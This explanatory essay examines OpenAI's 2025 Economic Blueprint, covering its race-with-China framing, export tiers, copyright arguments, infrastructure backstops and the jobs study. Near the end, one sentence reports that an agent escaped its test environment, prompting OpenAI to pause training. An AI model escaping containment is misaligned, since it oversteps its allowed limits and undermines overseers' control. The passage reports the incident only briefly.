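# OpenAI's Economic Blueprint and its case for AI infrastructure as a national priority

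## What the Blueprint is and how its argument runs

On 13 January 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published *AI in America: OpenAI's Economic Blueprint* (the Blueprint), a 15-page set of proposals to the United States government. It asks the government to speed up the building of power plants, data centres and transmission lines, to let American firms supply their best AI models to allied countries, and to replace a growing collection of state AI rules with a single national set. The main reason it gives is competition with China in AI, which it describes as a race that America "can and must win".

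Chris Lehane, then OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, signed the foreword. The Blueprint came out a week before Donald Trump returned to the White House. Bloomberg reported in *OpenAI Emphasizes China Competition in Pitch to a New Washington* (2025) that OpenAI had spent the previous year asking the Biden administration for help with data centres and energy. The company now had to make its case to a president-elect who seemed likely to undo much of Biden's AI policy.

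Lehane also announced a gathering in Washington on 30 January, hosted by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and a programme of state visits called Innovating for America. Bloomberg listed Pennsylvania, North Carolina and Alabama as stops, and Nover (2025), writing for GZERO, added New York. Axios reported in *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025) that OpenAI used the Washington event to announce a deal to run one of its reasoning models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The company also planned an off-the-record demonstration of unreleased tools at the event, its first such preview for US officials.

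OpenAI calls the Blueprint a "living document", and its launch post (2025) records an update on 20 February 2025. The February edition of *AI in America* (2025) adds three proposals on training. They would let families use money from 529 plans, which are tax-favoured education savings accounts, for courses for electricians and heating technicians, give companies incentives to plan training through a shared "backbone organization", and let schools buy AI tools faster. Almost everything else is unchanged, and the foreword still refers to the 30 January gathering as a future event. In March OpenAI (2025) presented its recommendations for the White House's AI Action Plan as building on the Blueprint, so the January text is the basis of the company's later lobbying.

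### Two earlier papers

OpenAI had already made much of this case in *Infrastructure is Destiny* (September 2024). That paper consists mostly of estimates of what one very large data centre would do for jobs and output in each of twelve states. It also argues briefly that "There is no third option" for AI infrastructure money, which will go either to projects that the United States backs or to projects that China backs.

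In its *Infrastructure Blueprint for the US* of 13 November 2024, eight days after the presidential election, OpenAI (2024) turned that argument into five proposals. Four of them reappear in the January Blueprint. Two are nearly unchanged: AI Economic Zones, where governments speed up permits for AI infrastructure, and government backstops, which are promises that lower investors' risk. A National Transmission Highway Act, covering power lines, data links and gas pipelines, became a "National AI Infrastructure Highway" without the gas pipelines. A North American Compact for AI became a compact among allies in general, and OpenAI cut a passage about data centres in the United Arab Emirates and its neighbours. OpenAI dropped the fifth proposal, which was to draw on the Navy's experience with about 100 small submarine reactors in building civilian ones, and kept only a general call to lead on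 fission and fusion. The 529 plans appear in the November paper, are missing in January, and return in February.

The Blueprint's additions matter more than its cuts. In November OpenAI listed three resources that determine who leads in AI (chips, data and energy), and in January it added talent. The regulatory proposals are also all new, as neither 2024 paper includes any proposals on state AI laws, safety testing or child protection. The tone changed too. In September OpenAI wrote of "New Deal-sized stakes" and a "cleaner" grid, but the Blueprint uses neither phrase.

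### The argument in five steps

OpenAI never sets its reasoning out in order. A fair reconstruction would be:

1. AI is a foundational technology, comparable to electricity, and a country's prosperity and security will come to depend on it.
2. Whoever leads in AI will shape the values it carries. If democracies do not lead, autocracies will.
3. Leadership depends on chips, data, energy and talent.
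4. Markets and current rules will not supply these fast enough.
5. The federal government should therefore act, by spending, by easing permits and by setting one national rulebook.

The electricity comparison comes from the 2024 papers and from Lehane's interviews. He told Axios that AI is "like electricity" (*OpenAI's new "blueprint"*, 2025). The Blueprint itself uses the vaguer phrase "infrastructure technology" and contrasts AI with social media. The contrast is useful to OpenAI because hardly anyone expects a government to help with a social network the way they expect it to help with a power grid.

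Step 2 depends on what OpenAI calls democratic AI, which it defines by three values. The first is a free market with fair competition. The second is freedom for developers and users to direct AI tools as they see fit, in exchange for following "common-sense standards" and being held accountable when they do not. The third is preventing governments from using AI to amass power, control their citizens, or threaten or coerce other states. This definition is narrower than the name suggests. It does not mention voters or legislatures deciding how AI develops, and its only checks on companies are competition and those unspecified standards. A reader could therefore want AI to reflect democratic values without accepting OpenAI's definition.

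Step 4 contains two claims. The first is that there is too little power and computing capacity, and that private money alone may not pay for more. The second is that there are too many rules, or at least too many different ones. The claims need separate evidence, and accepting the first is no particular reason to accept the second. Step 5 combines the remedies for both, which partly explains why readers who liked half of the document disliked the other half so much.

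The proposals fall into three chapters:

- *Competitiveness and Security* deals with frontier models, the most capable systems of the day. OpenAI wants the government to share intelligence on threats, to favour exports to allies over adversaries, and to offer voluntary testing that would spare companies some state regulation.
- *Rules of the Road* covers child safety, labels that show where AI-generated images and sound come from, and users' control over their tools and data. It casts the states as places to experiment with AI.
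- *Infrastructure as Destiny* has the longest list, from the right to train models on public information to zones, energy, the grid and federal backstops.

OpenAI words most of its requests to AI companies as "should" or "could". The exception is in the third chapter, which proposes "requiring AI companies" to provide computing power to public universities.

### The car and the red flag

A good part of Lehane's foreword is about the history of the car. He writes that Britain had some of the earliest cars but stunted the industry with the Red Flag Act of 1865, which limited cars to 4 miles per hour and required someone to walk ahead of each one with a flag. America instead built roads, its local officials welcomed cars, and it became the center of the world's car industry. Lehane argues that Washington should now clear the way for AI as it once did for the car.

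The British half is partly right. Parliament wrote the 1865 law for steam engines that hauled loads and farm machinery, and a later Act dropped the flag in 1878, as Motor Sport's *Red Flag* (2014) points out. The first car on British roads was a Benz that arrived in 1888, according to *The growth of motor traffic*, part of the study *Traffic in Towns*. By then the flag was gone, but the law still required a person to walk ahead of the car and set a low speed limit until 1896. In January of that year, a constable in Kent stopped William Arnold for driving his Benz at about eight miles per hour with nobody on foot ahead of it, and Arnold had to pay more than £4 in fines and costs. So the law did hold cars back for roughly eight years. After 1896 the industry grew quickly, and Britain had nearly 400,000 motor vehicles by 1914. Cheap coal, good steam engines and a small home market are other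 possible explanations for the slow start.

On the American side, the strongest support for Lehane comes from Canis (2021), in *Motor Vehicle Safety*, a report for Congress. In the car's early decades the United States regulated it lightly, through state rules and the industry's own standards, and many people thought the only useful thing Congress could do was help build roads. But federal road money came after mass motoring had begun, and it went through the states, which doesn't fit well with the Blueprint's picture of a federal government "preempting a state-by-state tangle of roads and rules". Weingroff (1996), in *Federal Aid Road Act of 1916*, describes roads as a state and local matter well into the twentieth century. A first bill for federal aid failed in 1902, and Congress passed one only in 1916, eight years after Ford brought out the Model T, partly because motorists had by then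 become a lobby. The Act offered the states $75 million over five years, covering half the cost of each project, and let them choose the roads, subject to federal approval.

Americans also welcomed the car less readily than Lehane suggests. Vermont passed its own red-flag law in 1894, as Kyprianou mentions in a post for the Open University's law school. The historian Peter Norton writes in *When Cities Treated Cars as Dangerous Intruders* that many Americans in the 1920s saw cars and their drivers as tyrants. The head of the Chicago Motor Club feared "almost unbearable restrictions" and concluded that the industry had to persuade city people that streets were for vehicles. Words such as "jaywalker" helped persuade them, Norton told the University of Virginia (2006). Officials may well have preferred cars to horses in 1905 and heard many complaints about cars by 1925, but Lehane leaves out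 the complaints.

His account also ends before federal safety regulation began. Highway deaths rose until 1966, when Congress unanimously passed a law that led to binding federal safety standards for every new car. Canis reports that the fatality rate fell 80 per cent over six decades and credits those standards together with better vehicle design. *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives*, from the federal road safety agency, NHTSA, estimates that the agency's standards prevented more than 860,000 deaths between 1968 and 2019, with benefits of $17.3 trillion against costs of about $1 trillion. NHTSA is evaluating its own standards, and carmakers would presumably have adopted some of the equipment anyway, but the benefits would exceed the costs even if the estimate were much lower. The cost-benefit study, by Simons, Blincoe and Kahane (2024), is dated December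 2024, a month before the Blueprint. State law mattered too. Seat belts saved about 800 lives a year before many states let police ticket people for not wearing them, and about 6,000 a year afterwards.

One feature of the later regime does suit OpenAI. NHTSA does not approve cars before they go on sale. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles and face recalls and penalties if they get it wrong, though the standards are compulsory. Cars were lightly regulated when the technology was young, and firm rules came only after many people had died. Whether that is a good plan for AI depends on whether its harms would also come gradually enough for a country to learn from them, which Lehane does not address.

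### First reactions

The press mostly read the Blueprint as a bid for the new administration's favour. Axios saw a company trying to secure its position in Washington just as Elon Musk, who had sued it, arrived there as Trump's ally. Bloomberg thought the pitch would probably appeal to Trump's team and noted that OpenAI had hired a lobbying firm headed by Jeff Miller, who was well known in Trump's circle. Altman had given $1 million to the inaugural fund. By March, Axios (2025) was reporting that the leading AI companies had moved from "begging for regulation" to talking about growth and beating China. Holger Mueller, an analyst, told SiliconANGLE in *OpenAI advocates for more funding and 'AI economic zones' to drive innovation* (2025) that the document was "a lobbying effort and nothing more than that", though he thought parts of it deserved attention.

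This reading has considerable merit, but it explains the Blueprint's presentation better than its contents. The September paper already described a choice between American and Chinese infrastructure, before anyone knew who would win the election. The regulatory requests came after the vote.

The angriest critic was Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI and its dangers. In *On the OpenAI Economic Blueprint*, he found the race rhetoric cynical and jingoistic, and took the red-flag story as a way of making any regulation of OpenAI look absurd. He complained that by page 7 the company had not mentioned a single downside risk. That is a little unfair, since page 7 lists criminal, terrorist and state-sponsored misuse, and the next page adds chemical, biological and nuclear threats. But OpenAI does not discuss the danger that worries him most, that advanced AI might kill everyone. His main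 substantive objection was to the voluntary testing scheme, which he said "cannot be the basis of our entire safety plan".

Chris McKay, who edits the AI news site Maginative, was friendlier and perhaps more damaging in an essay also titled *AI in America*. He recommended the Blueprint to his readers and admired it as lobbying, but complained that OpenAI had recast its corporate interests as national ones, asking for public money and regulatory relief with little detail on what it would give in return. He wanted an enforceable "Promise to America" with guaranteed access for public institutions, job targets that specified locations and wages, a share of revenue, and binding commitments on safety and transparency. He argued that the computing power for universities, which OpenAI could cite as a contribution, would train a workforce on OpenAI's own tools.

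Still, both men liked much of the document. Mowshowitz agreed with most of its actual requests, including the sharing of security information, secure facilities for testing models, and more energy. Albergotti (2025) made the plainest case in its favour in *OpenAI outlines how the US could lead the global AI race*, for Semafor, arguing that modernising the power grid has very little downside and would pay off even if AI never reached human-level generality. That seems right about the grid, but the argument doesn't depend on China or on the first two steps of OpenAI's reasoning. The more contested requests do depend on those steps. Albergotti also doubted that most Americans would come to see AI as a new space race that taxpayers should support.

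## The argument from competition with China: investment, exports and copyright

Several of the Blueprint's more contested requests, on investment, exports and copyright, rest on the argument that China gains if the United States does not act. Altman had already drawn the contrast behind this argument in a July 2024 Washington Post article, where he called control of AI the "urgent question of our time" and set "democratic AI" against an authoritarian kind (Ma, 2024, *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’*).

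This argument works only if the resource at stake could go to either country, if China would take it when America did not, and if the policy OpenAI recommends would change the result. OpenAI rarely defends these assumptions separately, and they hold to quite different degrees for money, AI models and training data.

### The $175 billion

In the Blueprint, OpenAI estimates that $175 billion is in "global funds awaiting investment in AI projects", and warns that it will flow to China-backed projects if the United States fails to attract it. The estimate comes from OpenAI's September 2024 paper, *Infrastructure is Destiny*, which explains it in a footnote. The footnote cites two industry reports and Preqin, a database of private investment funds, and lists the search settings OpenAI used. OpenAI counted infrastructure funds of five types, from "core" (safe assets with steady income) to "opportunistic"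 (riskier bets), in four sectors: energy, renewable energy, telecommunications and utilities. None of the settings concerned AI or China, so the total could have included a fund that planned to buy wind farms in Spain.

The September wording, "global infrastructure funds waiting to be committed", was fairly accurate. OpenAI (2024) repeated it that November in comments to the federal National Telecommunications and Information Administration. By January, OpenAI was describing the same $175 billion as waiting for AI projects in particular. In March 2025, Lehane (2025) raised the sum to "hundreds of billions of dollars" in OpenAI's submission to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), and gave no source. In June, OpenAI's *Ideas to Power Democratic AI* (2025), a paper introduced with a message to European governments, described the money as "hundreds of billions of dollars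 in foreign capital".

Funds like these could well invest in AI infrastructure, since data centres need power stations and fibre. But they are not necessarily waiting to do so, and they could invest in many other things, which is the "third option" that OpenAI said did not exist.

The evidence that China would receive the money is also thin. In the September paper, OpenAI says China's Digital Silk Road, a programme of technology deals abroad, supported 155 AI-related projects in 64 countries between 2000 and 2017. This shows that China builds abroad, but the count ends five years before ChatGPT came out, and OpenAI names no project that private infrastructure funds paid for. Chinese state banks have financed much of the country's overseas construction.

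The $175 billion is also small relative to the cost of data centres. OpenAI estimates that one five-gigawatt campus would cost $100 billion, so the whole sum would not pay for two. Eight days after the Blueprint came out, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, OpenAI's $500 billion programme of American data centres, alongside Trump. Although this money was committed rather than spent, it was nearly three times the supposed $175 billion pool, and the commitment came before Washington had adopted any of the Blueprint's proposals.

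Other figures also suggest that investors were not about to take their money to China. Stanford University's AI Index put private investment in AI in 2024 at $109 billion in the United States and $9.3 billion in China. The true gap is narrower, because that comparison leaves out much of what the Chinese state spends, but OpenAI was worried about private money. Early in 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together planned more than $600 billion of capital spending for the year, most of it on AI. The United States may still struggle to turn money into working data centres, since China adds electricity capacity much faster, but that is a construction problem, separate from any loss of investors to China.

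### Selling models to allies

The argument is stronger for exports. A government that wants AI for its hospitals or tax office can choose an American or a Chinese supplier, and will probably be slow to switch once it has built its systems around one. The Blueprint therefore calls for export policies that let companies share frontier models with allies and partners, while limiting exports to adversaries that might misuse the models or copy the technology.

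The Blueprint also proposes a Compact for AI, under which allied countries would ease each other's access to capital and supply chains and agree to common security standards. The Compact could later grow into a network that competes with China's infrastructure alliances. OpenAI does not specify which countries would join first, what the standards would require or what would happen to a member that broke them.

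OpenAI also wants the same export policies to preserve a "vibrant and innovative open-source community", which is hard to reconcile with keeping models from adversaries. Anyone can download a model once a company has published its weights, the numbers that make it work. In March Lehane called the choice between open and closed models a false one and argued that America needs both. That may be right as commercial strategy, but export controls can then cover only the closed models.

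The March submission covers exports in much more detail. The outgoing Biden administration issued its AI diffusion rule on the day the Blueprint appeared. The rule sorted countries into three tiers for access to advanced chips. Close allies could buy freely, most countries faced caps, and China and other countries under an arms embargo were shut out. Lehane wanted to keep the tiers, drop the caps for the top tier and move many more countries into it.

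| Tier | Who would be in it | What would follow |
|---|---|---|
| I | Allies, and countries that commit to democratic AI principles and pose a low risk of passing chips on | No national caps on compute; security rules for data centres, which could include a ban on Chinese equipment |
| II | Countries that have failed to stop American chips or technology from reaching Tier III | Stricter controls, with help to qualify for Tier I |
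| III | China, a few countries aligned with it, and others under a US arms embargo | No access to democratic AI systems; strict chip controls, possibly wider than before |

Lehane explains the scheme in sales terms. The "total addressable market" is every country except China and its few allies, and the "serviceable" market is the countries that would prefer to build on "democratic rails". The two ideas do not fit together perfectly. Democracy is part of the test for Tier I, but the test for Tier II is only about smuggling, so the scheme has no obvious place for an autocracy that prevents smuggling and has no ties to Beijing.

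In May 2025 OpenAI announced a large data centre project in the United Arab Emirates, a federation of hereditary monarchies, as its first partnership under a programme meant to spread democratic AI. The deal can be defended as serving American influence, on the ground that the Emirates would otherwise have bought Chinese technology, but that leaves open whether Emiratis get any of the freedoms in OpenAI's definition of democratic AI.

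On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the diffusion rule and its tiers. The decision removed the caps OpenAI disliked, along with the framework it had wanted to keep.

Washington has since put more effort into promoting AI exports. According to Sina's *美国启动AI出口计划 邀请企业提交海外销售方案* (2026), the Commerce Department picked its first 33 export packages in November 2026, each put together by several companies, and was to take applications for specific foreign deals from the end of that month. The department also runs what the International Trade Administration's *National SI Center* (2026) calls a "primary national gateway" for such exports ("SI" is the administration's new name for AI). In August, PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026) covered a State Department programme to speed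 up trade in AI-related materials with allies. The programme resembles the supply-chain half of the Compact.

It is less clear whether any of this changes who buys what. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, urge the administration to use the programme as economic statecraft and to keep it from becoming a way of approving deals that companies would have pursued anyway. The same objection applies to OpenAI's argument, because a sale may benefit the seller but takes nothing away from China if the country would have bought American products anyway.

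Export controls have also continued, and they have affected American companies as well as adversaries. In 2026 the Commerce Department restricted exports of two models from Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main American competitors. It lifted the limits on 30 June after reviewing national security concerns, as Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026), in *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*, expected Anthropic to reactivate the models for their users, so customers had evidently lost access for a while. OpenAI did not anticipate this in the Blueprint, which describes a government that limits exports to hostile states and otherwise helps companies sell. Chip controls also still have loopholes. In November the department issued a rule to close one, according to Dille (2026) in *Commerce Department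 moves to close AI chip loophole*.

### OpenAI for Countries

In May 2025, OpenAI began its own version of the export policy, called OpenAI for Countries. It offered governments help building data centres in their own countries, a version of ChatGPT adapted to their language and public services, and a joint fund for start-ups (OpenAI, 2025). In return, partner countries would invest in the wider Stargate project, and so in "continued US-led AI leadership". OpenAI's first goal was to set up ten projects in coordination with the US government.

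Some later deals are much more modest. On 17 November 2026, OpenAI announced a partnership with Chile to train civil servants and help start-ups build applications. The partnership is supported by the Commerce Department's export programme, in which OpenAI is an "anchor partner". *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agreement is non-binding and includes no investment commitments.

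OpenAI's pitch to governments has also changed. In *How countries can end the capability overhang* (2026), George Osborne, the former British finance minister who heads the programme, bases his case on differences in how much countries use AI. Among more than 70 countries where ChatGPT is most popular, some use three times as much of its advanced reasoning per person as others, and income alone does not explain the difference. Osborne warns that countries which fall behind may find it hard to catch up. A government can take this warning seriously even if it cares little whether the United States or China wins the competition.

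### Copyright

Unlike money or customers, training data can be copied without anyone losing it. OpenAI asks in the Blueprint that AI be able to learn from "universal, publicly available information, just like humans do", and that creators be protected against unauthorised digital replicas. It adds that developers in other countries ignore intellectual property owners, so they will train AI on the same content whatever America decides.

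In March OpenAI made the claim much stronger, and it described the copyright section as an update to the Blueprint. The update relies on fair use, the American doctrine that allows some copying without permission, especially when the copier makes something new. Lehane argues that training qualifies because models extract patterns from works without replacing them or eroding their commercial value. He writes that the race is "effectively over" if Chinese developers can use any data they like while American firms lose the protection of fair use.

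If Lehane is right that Chinese developers will train on whatever they can get, American copyright law will not affect their access to data, but it can change how much American companies have to pay. Without fair use, those companies could still buy licences, as OpenAI already had from the Associated Press, Axel Springer and News Corp. The bill could be huge, and there would be gaps in the data where owners refused or could not be found. Whether that would end the race depends on the size of the bill, which Lehane does not estimate. His argument that small companies with limited budgets would suffer most is stronger, but it concerns competition among American firms.

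His requests are milder than the warning. He says China benefits from the lack of a statute protecting AI training, yet he doesn't ask Congress to pass one. He wants the government to resist foreign copyright rules, check whether American firms have enough data, release more of its own records, and weigh in on lawsuits where "pro-innovation principles are at risk". He also wants strong protection against the theft of chip designs and model weights, but doesn't ask for similar protection for the work of writers and musicians.

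More than 400 people in film, television and music, including Ben Stiller and Cate Blanchett, wrote to OSTP that month to oppose what OpenAI and Google were asking for. They argued that AI companies worth billions could negotiate licences as other industries do, and that the US could lead in AI without sacrificing its creative industries.

The first American rulings came in 2025 and reached different conclusions. In February a federal judge in Delaware rejected a fair use defence from Ross Intelligence, which had used Thomson Reuters's legal summaries to build a competing research tool that was not generative AI. In June, in California, Judge William Alsup held that Anthropic's training on books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Two days later Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the writers suing it had made the wrong arguments, but warned that training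 without permission would be illegal in many cases.

The two California judges disagreed about the Blueprint's comparison with human learning. Alsup likened the authors' complaint to objecting that schools teach children to write. Chhabria thought the analogy was poor because a child who learns from books does not become a product that lets one person turn out countless competing works. Chhabria seems right about the effect on the market. The analogy may describe how a model learns, but the harm authors fear comes from how much it can then produce. Trial judges' decisions do not bind other courts, so these rulings left the law unsettled.

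Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the claims over pirated books. This is only a partial test of Lehane's warning, because licensing everything a model learns from could cost far more. But the large settlement did not stop Anthropic from competing. Less than a year later, the Commerce Department considered its models too sensitive to export freely.

### How close the race is, and whether to run it

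A week after the Blueprint came out, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download. In the March submission, Lehane describes R1's abilities as "at best on par with several US models" but takes the model as evidence that America's lead "is not wide and is narrowing". He also warns that Beijing could compel DeepSeek to manipulate its models, and compares building on them to building on equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company.

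Lehane lists four advantages for China. Two are China's ability to marshal resources quickly and to push its technology through the Belt and Road programme of loans and construction. The other two are state AI laws in America and copyright rules in democracies, both of which OpenAI wanted to change anyway. R1 is poor evidence for the last two, since American labs were already training on copyrighted work and few state AI laws were in force when it appeared.

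He was right that the lead was narrow. According to the AI Index, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one on a popular leaderboard shrank from about 9 per cent in January 2024 to under 2 per cent in February 2025. At the end of 2026 the strongest models are still American and the best Chinese ones are some months behind, though China leads in models that anyone can download. This weakens the investment argument, because if China could come so close with a small fraction of the private money, attracting more of it to America is unlikely to decide which country leads.

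A lead of a few months is probably not worth very much in ordinary commerce. It could be worth a great deal if AI systems start to improve themselves, because the leader's rivals might then never catch up, but that is also when hurrying would be most dangerous. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has written that the possibility of such self-improvement calls for "extreme caution", as OpenAI noted in a 2026 post on AI policy.

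Critics of the race framing argue that if each side believes it must not come second, each has a reason to test less and release sooner, which makes the danger worse. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, subtitled "No Winners, Many Losers", traces America's controls to the ideas that restricting chips is a way to govern AI and that a country should exploit the choke points in its rivals' supply chains. The law professor Lawrence Lessig takes a similar view in *Competition alone won't secure the future of AI* (2026), citing arms control as proof that governments can cooperate against a shared threat. His essay was distributed through China Daily, a state newspaper with an obvious interest in that message, but the United States and the Soviet Union did sign arms treaties despite their distrust of each other.

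OpenAI has moved some way towards these critics. In November 2025 it asked the leading labs to agree on "mechanisms to reduce race dynamics", in recommendations quoted by Rediff (2025). In its own text, OpenAI also called for labs and governments to report regularly on the effects of AI. No heading in the policy agenda that OpenAI (2026) published in June covers China, exports or copyright. In September Altman told the UN Security Council that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI.

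The biggest change came on 30 November 2026, when Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they still grant that countries have a growing stake in having the most capable systems. But they add a "human" perspective to the commercial and national ones, and they want every lab to accept the same rules so that competition does not leave cautious labs behind. In 2025, OpenAI had used competition as a reason to relieve American companies of rules.

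That answers the critics' main complaint in principle. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs kept to it, or what would happen to a lab that did not. An agreement that left out Chinese labs would revive the old argument about competition with China. Yet in September, after an agent escaped from its test environment, OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its most capable models without any such agreement, "at a real competitive cost".

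## The infrastructure programme and who would pay for it

The last chapter of OpenAI's Blueprint proposes ways to get data centres built, which takes electricity, permits and a great deal of borrowed money. The Blueprint does not estimate what any of these proposals would cost, so the best way to work out who would pay is to look at what government would give and receive under each one.

### Four instruments

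In AI Economic Zones, local, state and federal authorities would approve solar farms, wind farms and nuclear reactors much faster than they do now. In March 2025 Lehane added that the zones could exempt projects from review under the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study a project's effects before approving it. Faster approval would cost the Treasury little, and the burden would fall mostly on neighbours, who would lose a chance to object.

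OpenAI wants "dramatically increased" federal spending on power and data lines, along with quicker approval, for its proposed National AI Infrastructure Highway. The case for it is good. Lehane later cited Cardinal-Hickory Creek, a Midwestern transmission line that took 13 years to complete, and noted that such projects often stall while the parties argue over which customers will pay through higher bills. Federal money would end some of those arguments by moving the cost from electricity customers to taxpayers, who would at least get a grid that serves everyone.

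Computing power for public universities is the only instrument under which companies would give something to the public. In November 2024 OpenAI suggested that states that subsidised a project could claim a share of its compute. The Blueprint goes further and would require AI companies to supply "meaningful amounts" even if they had received no subsidy, so that Kansas, for example, could set up a centre for AI in farming. OpenAI does not specify how much compute companies would supply, at what price or to which universities. Lehane repeated the proposal in March 2025 but left it out of his next submission, in October.

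Federal backstops are the most contentious of the four. OpenAI wants the government to offer offtake commitments (promises to buy the output) and credit enhancements such as loan guarantees.

Suppose a developer wants to borrow $1 billion for a power plant and lenders ask for 8 per cent interest. With a federal guarantee they accept 5 per cent, because they will be repaid whatever happens, and the developer saves $30 million in the first year. Suppose also that there is a 10 per cent chance of default on the whole loan, and that the government would recover half of it by selling the plant. Taxpayers then have a 10 per cent chance of losing $500 million, which is an expected loss of $50 million.

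A loan guarantee saves the developer interest every year, so over the life of the loan the savings could be several times the expected loss. But lenders charge for more than the average loss because defaults tend to come together in a slump. A guarantee transfers that risk to taxpayers, usually for a fee that may not cover it. The risk from one guaranteed plant is small, but a hundred plants that all depend on demand for AI could fail in the same year.

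In return, the plants "would be considered strategic national assets". OpenAI doesn't explain whether this status would give the public ownership, a share of the profits or a claim on the electricity.

### The jobs study

OpenAI bases its claims about public benefits on its September 2024 study, *Infrastructure is Destiny*. To estimate the benefits for each state, OpenAI ran the spending of a hypothetical $100 billion campus, with 5 gigawatts of power and 2 million AI chips, through an input-output model from the firm IMPLAN. This is essentially a large table of who buys from whom. When a data centre spends a dollar on electricity, the table shows what the utility usually spends on repairs and wages, and then what the utility's workers spend in local shops.

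For a Texas campus in operation, the calculation runs as follows:

| Where the jobs are | Jobs |
|---|---|
| At the data centre (80 people per 100 megawatts) | 4,000 |
| At its suppliers | 27,933 |
| In businesses where all these workers spend their wages | 16,346 |
| Total | 48,279 |

The model adds eleven jobs for every person working at the campus. The supplier jobs depend on the campus spending $28 billion a year, and the estimated boost to output assumes it earns $40 billion a year. Both figures come from OpenAI's internal analysis. The $40 billion figure was bold, since more than a year later OpenAI expected annualised revenue of a little over $20 billion for the entire company.

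A more basic problem is that an input-output model treats workers and capital as if they were idle. It cannot subtract the electrician who leaves a hospital project for a data centre, or the factory that a lender would otherwise have financed. Such a model therefore cannot establish that the operating jobs are "net new", as OpenAI calls them. OpenAI's own later evidence suggests that this displacement could be large. In October 2025 Lehane (2025) reported that the company's five-year building plans would need about 20 per cent of the country's existing workforce in skilled trades such as specialised electricians and mechanics. Most of those people presumably have jobs already. The same month, Axios (2025) noted that spending on factory construction had fallen 2.5 per cent during the year while spending on data centres had risen almost 18 per cent. Tariffs and interest rates may explain some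 of the fall in factory building, but it is hard to reconcile with the promise of reindustrialisation.

OpenAI calls its estimates "intentionally low" because they leave out new power plants and chip factories. The construction figures also exclude computers and networking equipment, so OpenAI estimates that a $100 billion campus would add only $7.1 billion to Texas's output while it is being built. Neither exclusion accounts for workers drawn from elsewhere.

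A headcount at a working site would be better evidence of employment than any model. The first Stargate campus, in Abilene, Texas, was already training and running models by January 2026, but OpenAI gave no headcount for any site in its October 2025 submission or in its January post on Stargate's host communities. At the study's ratio, a one-gigawatt campus would employ 800 people, and each permanent job at the study's hypothetical campus would require $25 million of investment. That is few jobs for a campus of its size, though towns may still want one for the construction work and tax revenue.

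In his October submission, Lehane also claims that the first $1 trillion of AI infrastructure could add more than 5 per cent to GDP growth over three years. He attributes the figure to an internal analysis but doesn't describe the method.

### From power plants to chips

The Blueprint gives only one example of something to backstop, new energy sources. Over the next nine months, OpenAI's requests shifted steadily towards the data centres themselves.

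In March 2025 Lehane wrote that data centres are expensive, "particularly for newcomers" competing with the established cloud companies. He supported a sovereign wealth fund, tax credits, loans, and government purchases and guarantees. The purchases and guarantees would supply the government with compute and show investors that demand existed. He also wanted the government to use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to put data centres' orders for gas turbines and transformers ahead of other customers'. This would cost taxpayers almost nothing, but a utility or hospital that needed the same transformer would have to wait longer.

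OpenAI's *Electrons Are Destiny* (2025), published in September, introduced the "electron gap" with China. It proposed federal loan guarantees to help AI companies buy American-made chips. Chipmakers would then know they had buyers, and AI companies would borrow more cheaply.

The October submission to OSTP set a national target of 100 gigawatts of new generating capacity a year. In 2024, China had added 429 gigawatts and the United States 51. The gap is very large, though somewhat smaller than these figures imply, because most of China's new capacity was solar and wind, which generate well below their maximum on average. Lehane writes that China's 429 gigawatts were more than half of global growth and America's 51 were 12 per cent. These can't both be shares of the same total, because 51 is 12 per cent of about 425, which is less than China added by itself.

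It is less clear how much of the 100 gigawatts AI needs. OpenAI's 2024 study cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that data centres would require about 47 gigawatts of additional capacity through 2030, less than half of what Lehane wanted in a single year. Demand forecasts have risen since, and he meant the target to cover retiring plants and ordinary growth as well. Still, a case for that much new power has to rest on demand from the whole economy, not just from AI.

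Some of Lehane's proposals for reaching the target would cost the public very little. He wanted the rest of the country to adopt the Texas practice of connecting large customers before all the grid upgrades are finished, on condition that they cut their consumption when supply is tight. Others would cost a lot, including grants, loans and guarantees for makers of grid parts and materials, a national reserve of copper, aluminium and rare earths, and an extension of the Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit to AI data centres. Congress had created the credit for chip factories and raised it in 2025 to 35 per cent of the investment. If all of a $100 billion campus qualified, the credit would be worth $35 billion.

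### The backstop dispute

On 5 November 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, told a Wall Street Journal conference that the company was looking to banks, private equity and perhaps government to help finance its chips. According to the transcript in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI Sarah Friar sparks firestorm* (2025), she described "the backstop, the guarantee that allows the financing to happen", which would lower the cost of borrowing and let companies borrow more. When the interviewer asked whether she meant a federal backstop for chip investment, Friar replied "Exactly", but added that nothing was under way.

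Many people took Friar's remarks as a request for a bailout. That evening she posted that "OpenAI is not seeking a government backstop for our infrastructure commitments" and that the word "backstop" had "muddied the point", according to Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree*. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said the next day that there would be no federal bailout. Dataconomy quotes him as saying that the country had at least five major frontier companies and that if one failed, others would take its place.

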